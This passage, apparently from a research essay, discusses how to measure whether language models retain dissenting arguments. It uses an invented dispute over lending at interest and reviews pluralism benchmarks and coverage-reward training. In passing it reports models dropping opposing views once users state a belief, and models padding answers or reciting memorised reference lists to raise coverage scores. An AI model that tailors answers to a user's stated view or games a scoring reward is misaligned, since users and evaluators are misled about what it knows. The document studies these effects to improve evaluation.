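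Splitting comments into atomic claims lets a long comment contribute several viewpoints and prevents a model from getting credit for the whole comment when it repeats only one sentence. But atomic claims can be too small for moral arguments. An answer could contain both claims in the permitters' first argument without concluding that the ban doesn't cover merchants. Each item in a reference set for arguments should therefore include the premises, the conclusion, and the connection between them.

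Mundada and colleagues found that coverage falls when users reveal what they believe, because models leave out opposing views. This happened even though the researchers had asked for a range of views, with a set number of opinions in one answer. In an extra experiment on personal conflicts, GPT-4.1 also became worse at choosing the more popular of two opinions when the user stated a belief, with its accuracy falling from 77.4% to 71.2%.

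This is a serious problem for internal dissent. A member who says "I believe that our law forbids interest" may get fewer of the arguments of those who permit it than someone who gives no opinion, although that member probably knows those arguments least. A test that uses only neutral questions would miss this effect.

Checking whether an answer contains a viewpoint is also error-prone. The judge model agreed with human raters 80% of the time on 100 pairs of answers and viewpoints. When it erred, it was usually too lenient, accepting opinions on the same topic that made a subtly different point. Mundada and colleagues reply that this leniency applies to every model they tested, so comparisons between models still hold. But the score itself must be accurate to show whether a model has kept a particular argument. A lenient judge might accept "borrowers should pay what they agreed to pay" as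 the argument from lost profit.

### Models as judges of distinct arguments

*PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether models can tell arguments apart. It used 762 opinions for and against 100 propositions from Kialo, a website that organises debates into short arguments on each side. GPT-4o rewrote each opinion as five longer versions that imitated Reddit comments. Twelve models and some human participants then did three tasks.

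| Task | Range of accuracy across models | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Count the distinct opinions in a passage | 6.4% to 36.2% | 44.0% |
| Match a rewritten opinion to its original | 6.0% to 85.4% | 90.6% |
| Decide which side a mixed passage favours | 29.6% to 76.4% | 85.6% |

When models miscounted, they usually found too many opinions. On the 47 passages that every model got wrong, 71.5% of the answers were too high and 24.6% too low. One passage contained eight pieces of text but only four opinions, because four of the pieces were rewordings of the claim that schools harm students' mental health by enforcing conformity. A judge with this weakness could count one argument three times if a model phrased it three ways, so Model E's list of twelve might look more varied than it is.

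People didn't count well either. They gave the exact number less than half the time, and their average error of 1.01 was slightly larger than GPT-4o-mini's 0.94. The task is probably part of the difficulty, because nothing in a passage determines how different two reasons must be to count separately. A reference set needs written rules for this, with examples, before anyone scores an answer.

In the matching task, six of the twelve models chose the wrong argument on the right side more often than they failed to choose any argument on that side. The other six showed the opposite pattern. Same-side mistakes mostly involved overlapping arguments, such as that trophy hunting pays for conservation and that it benefits local communities. A judge that makes this mistake will detect a dissenting position but record the wrong reason for it, while one that gets the side wrong may miss the dissent altogether.

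In the third task, every model misjudged 34 of the passages, and in 20 of them the writer began by conceding a point to the other side. Internal critics often start this way because they argue from premises they share with the majority. A critic of a ban on interest might write, "Scripture does forbid interest, and rightly, because it protects the hungry, but a shipowner is not hungry." A judge that gives too much weight to the opening could record this as support for the ban.

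None of the twelve models is newer than 2025, so current models may do better. Before using any model as a judge, a researcher can test it on pairs of similar arguments and on passages that open with a concession, both taken from the tradition's own material.

### Training models to cover more views

Developers can use coverage to train models as well as to test them. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, rewarded small models for answers that matched more of the perspectives on a list. Their reward has three parts:

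reward = coverage (up to 1.5) + uniqueness (up to 0.3) + format (up to 0.2)

Uniqueness is the share of perspectives in an answer that don't repeat one another. To measure coverage, a similarity program pairs each perspective in the answer with at most one on the list, so one vague sentence can't count for several items.

The training worked well on new situations from the same dataset. Another model estimated how far each answer supported the perspectives on the list, from 0 to 100. Before training, Qwen3-8B averaged 27.3 when Fu and colleagues asked it for several perspectives. After training, it averaged 47.2 without being asked, while GPT-5.4 averaged 39.2 when asked explicitly. The training also helped on other questions, in an adapted version of OvertonBench with a model as judge. Qwen3-8B improved from 0.337 to 0.428 on that test, but GPT-5.4 scored higher, at 0.441.

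Training on coverage can also produce padding. When Fu and colleagues removed the reward for uniqueness from the training of a smaller model, its answers kept getting longer but didn't end up covering more. They interpret the added length as an attempt to raise coverage. When they gave uniqueness the same weight as coverage, the model repeated itself less but covered fewer perspectives. Its average score fell from 54.6 to 43.7 on questions with five listed perspectives.

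The main reason for caution is the list. Fu and colleagues call its entries human perspectives, but an OpenAI model originally wrote them and people then reviewed them. The researchers also used a model to add more wherever a situation had fewer than five. They acknowledge that the data may lean towards the values of majority groups. A model trained this way has learned to reproduce another model's account of how people disagree, so any argument that the other model did not produce would still be missing.

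### Rulings sorted by school

Some religious traditions have long written records of disagreement. Sunni Islamic law has four major schools, the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, which recognise one another as valid but sometimes give different rulings. Several benchmarks use the written record of these differences.

For *IslamicMMLU*, Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues (2026) used models to extract 2,163 rulings from an encyclopedia of the four schools, then wrote 4,000 multiple-choice questions about them. Some questions name a school, and a model has to match the ruling to it. For example, the Shafi'i school regards praying the five daily prayers in congregation as a communal duty, the Hanbali school as an individual duty, and the Maliki school as recommended. A professor of comparative jurisprudence at Al-Azhar University in Cairo reviewed 213 of the questions and approved 207. Two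 of the three that the professor rejected had attributed a ruling to the wrong school, an error that specialist review should catch.

Another 800 questions don't specify a school, and each of the four options is the correct ruling in a different school. The answers show which school's rulings the model picks most often. Abdelaal and colleagues treat a model as unbiased if 25% of its answers match each school. Unlike a survey, this target gives every school equal weight regardless of its size. But it is still a target for shares of answers, so a model with no information about Islamic law would meet it by choosing at random.

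*Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025) also sorts rulings by the four Sunni schools, using the Kuwaiti Fiqh Encyclopedia, and tests whether models can answer from the perspective of each. *IslamicLegalBench* is smaller, with 718 items, but covers seven schools.

For lending, the closest real material is in *SAHM* (2026), a benchmark on Islamic finance. Its compilers found significant disputes among legal schools in 32 of its 407 questions about riba, the interest or usury that Islamic law prohibits. Disputes were more common on zakat, the obligatory charitable payment, occurring in 173 of 792 questions. On disputed questions, the scoring accepts any legitimate ruling. That is fair to a model that follows a minority school, but a model that always gave the same school's ruling and never mentioned another could get full marks.

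Unlike survey matching, these benchmarks record positions regardless of how many people hold them today. Most of their questions test the position and the school that holds it, two of the five parts of dissent. The same books often contain the reasons for these positions. Abdelaal and colleagues also extracted the evidence behind rulings, and other researchers could use such material to test arguments.

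### A test built from a tradition's own record

A researcher could combine the best features of these tests. OvertonBench lets people who hold a view judge the answers, PluralEval checks what an answer states, and the Islamic benchmarks start from a tradition's own texts. A test of retained dissent could proceed as follows:

1. Compilers choose disputes from the tradition's record, including recorded minority rulings, commentaries, letters, pamphlets and trial transcripts. They note the source and date of every argument.
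2. They write an entry for each argument under the five parts of dissent.
3. Adherents of each school check the entries for their own school. They correct anything that sounds like an opponent's summary and add what is missing. For a school with no living adherents, specialists check the entries against its surviving texts.
4. Researchers ask ordinary questions that don't mention disagreement, and then ask for the dissent. The requests go from vague ("Does anyone disagree?") to specific ("How do the permitters argue?").
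5. They repeat the questions with users who state a belief on either side.
6. Adherents and trained scorers mark each part separately, without knowing which model wrote the answer. They also judge whether any argument outside the list is genuine.

Adherents should check the entries before they see any model's answers, because a fluent answer might influence what they regard as their own argument. If members of a school disagree about what the school argues, the entry should record both versions.

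Each unprompted question needs to be asked many times because a model may mention an argument in only some of its answers. Twenty disputes, with five questions each and 30 answers per question, would produce 3,000 answers from every model. Two people could not read that many carefully for every new release. A model judge could sort the answers first, and people could then check a sample and every answer the judge marks as uncertain.

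### Scoring the lending dispute

Suppose the record of the lending dispute contains nine items: the three arguments, the premise behind each, one objection, the reply to it, and the attribution of the arguments to a school of judges in the port towns. Those who forbid interest object that a tenant gives back the same house, while a borrower spends the lender's coins. Those who permit it reply that the lender goes without the money just as the owner goes without the house.

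A member asks a new invented model, model F, whether to charge a cousin interest on a loan to open a shop. It replies that the law forbids this, though some permit it when the borrower isn't poor. The member then asks why some permit it. Model F gives all three reasons and connects two of them to the law. It adds that adults should be free to make contracts.

| Part of dissent | Items in the record | Unprompted answer | Answer on request |
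|---|---|---|---|
| Minority position | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reasons | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Appeal to shared premises | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Replies to the majority | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Identity of the critics | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On request, model F states six of the nine items, and three of its four reasons are valid. Another model could also score six of nine by giving the position, two reasons, one premise, the reply and the school. Model F's users would get every reason but not the permitters' reply to the majority, while the other model's users would miss a whole argument. A single total would hide this difference, and so would an average of the two columns, because model F can state far more than it volunteers.

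Model F could get these scores whatever its survey answers were, so measuring both how it answers surveys and what it can explain requires both tests.

### False balance

The most common worry about rewarding coverage is false balance, presenting views as equally well supported when they aren't. If a model gets a point for every argument it mentions, it has an incentive to give a paragraph each to a weak minority case and a strong majority one. In a religious dispute, readers might also conclude that a tradition is evenly divided when almost all its members agree.

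Coverage doesn't require equal space, and reporting that some people argue for a position doesn't endorse it. An answer can give the permitters' arguments in three sentences, say that most members reject them, and explain why. The scorers could mark an answer down if it misstates how widely a view is held, using survey shares as the correct figure for living members.

Factual errors need separate treatment. If a permitter argued that interest has never ruined a borrower, a good answer would include the argument and a note that the claim is false. Leaving it out would give an incomplete picture of what permitters say, and repeating it without comment would mislead the user.

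For some questions, describing a disagreement distracts from the answer. Someone who asks when a festival begins doesn't want three schools' views of the calendar if all three give the same date. Full coverage is therefore the wrong target for unprompted answers. Before the test, adherents of several schools could mark the questions on which a member would need to know about the dispute, for instance because it affects what the member may do. Only those questions would count towards the unprompted score.

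OvertonBench relies on Sorensen and colleagues' definition of a reasonable answer to limit false balance, but in practice it counts every group the software finds as a viewpoint, including groups of one. A tradition-based test would also have to decide how to treat dissenters who call for violence. Compilers may have good reasons to exclude their arguments, but they should publish the exclusions so that readers can tell a deliberate omission from a gap in the record.

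There is also some evidence that a model can look balanced while covering few views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared seven models' coverage scores on the political questions with another study's ratings of their political slant. The models that people rated as leaning more towards the Democrats tended to cover more viewpoints (the correlation between coverage and slant score was −0.41, with lower slant scores meaning a stronger Democratic lean). Seven models are far too few to establish a pattern, but one could arise because a vague, centrist answer seems balanced and may leave out all the arguments.

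### Which arguments belong on the list

Without a rule for which arguments to include, a reference set could grow forever. A tradition with millions of members produces many private theories, and a model shouldn't lose marks for each one it omits. Requiring a minimum number of supporters would solve this problem, but it would also exclude the lone critics deliberately recorded in the Mishnah.

A better rule would include an argument if it appeals to premises the tradition accepts and if at least one other member answered it, adopted it or wrote it down for others to consider. Rabbi Eliezer's view would qualify because his colleagues argued with him, but a theory that someone posted once and nobody discussed would not. Researchers can also compare models under the same length limit, such as 300 words. This removes the advantage of padding and shows which arguments a model prioritizes.

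The rule's obvious weakness is that it excludes critics whom everyone ignored. Women, slaves and people who couldn't write may have had excellent arguments that no scholar bothered to answer. Authorities also destroyed books. A list drawn from a tradition's official texts would repeat these exclusions, and a model that repeated them too could still get a perfect score. This is probably the most serious limit on the approach, since the missing arguments may be the ones a critic today would most want to find.

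Compilers can reduce the problem by using other kinds of evidence, such as court records, songs and opponents' hostile accounts, and by labelling how each argument survived. They can ask present-day members who feel excluded what they would add. They can also score validity by asking adherents instead of checking the list. If a model produces an unlisted argument and adherents accept it, the compilers can add it.

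Evaluators can also estimate how many arguments are missing by adapting a method ecologists use to count animals. Ecologists catch and mark one sample, then catch a second and count how many are already marked. Suppose two teams independently compile lists of 20 and 18 arguments, and 12 appear on both. The estimated total is 20 × 18 / 12 = 30. Together the teams found 26, so about four are probably missing. The method assumes that arguments are equally hard for both teams to find and that the teams work independently. If both use the same libraries, they will miss the same ignored critics, and the true number will be higher than the estimate.

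Even with a good list, a coverage score weights every argument equally, so a high score can hide a pattern in which arguments are missing. Majer and colleagues found that some models covered a broad range of opinions but underrepresented the rarer ones. Researchers should therefore report which arguments a model omits most often, and whether they come from the same school or the same kind of critic.

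### Recited lists

Once a reference set is public, developers can train models on it. A model might then repeat the permitters' three arguments word for word whenever someone mentions a loan, and score perfectly without being able to use any of them. This could easily happen with a reward like the one Fu and colleagues designed, which is higher when a model's sentences resemble those on a list.

A recited argument has some value. The Mishnah is itself a list that students memorised, and a later court can use a memorised opinion. But a member with a new problem needs to know what the argument implies, and a researcher can test that with cases that aren't in the record. Each of the permitters' arguments, taken alone, leads to a different pattern of rulings:

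| Case | The ban protects the poor | Compensation for lost profit | Rent for a useful thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hungry widow borrows to buy food, and the lender would otherwise have invested the money | Interest forbidden | Interest permitted | Interest permitted |
| A merchant borrows to buy a ship, and the lender would otherwise have left the money in a chest | Interest permitted | Interest forbidden | Interest permitted |

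A model that has only memorized the wording cannot reliably fill in this table. If it can apply the arguments, its answers will also show that the permitters disagree with each other about the widow, although all of them would choose "permit" on the survey.

Researchers can also keep some arguments secret, but this is hard when the sources are in libraries. New cases are easier to supply. Adherents could write a fresh set for each round of testing and agree on the rulings before any model is tested on them. If they can't agree on what their own argument implies, researchers should record that disagreement too.
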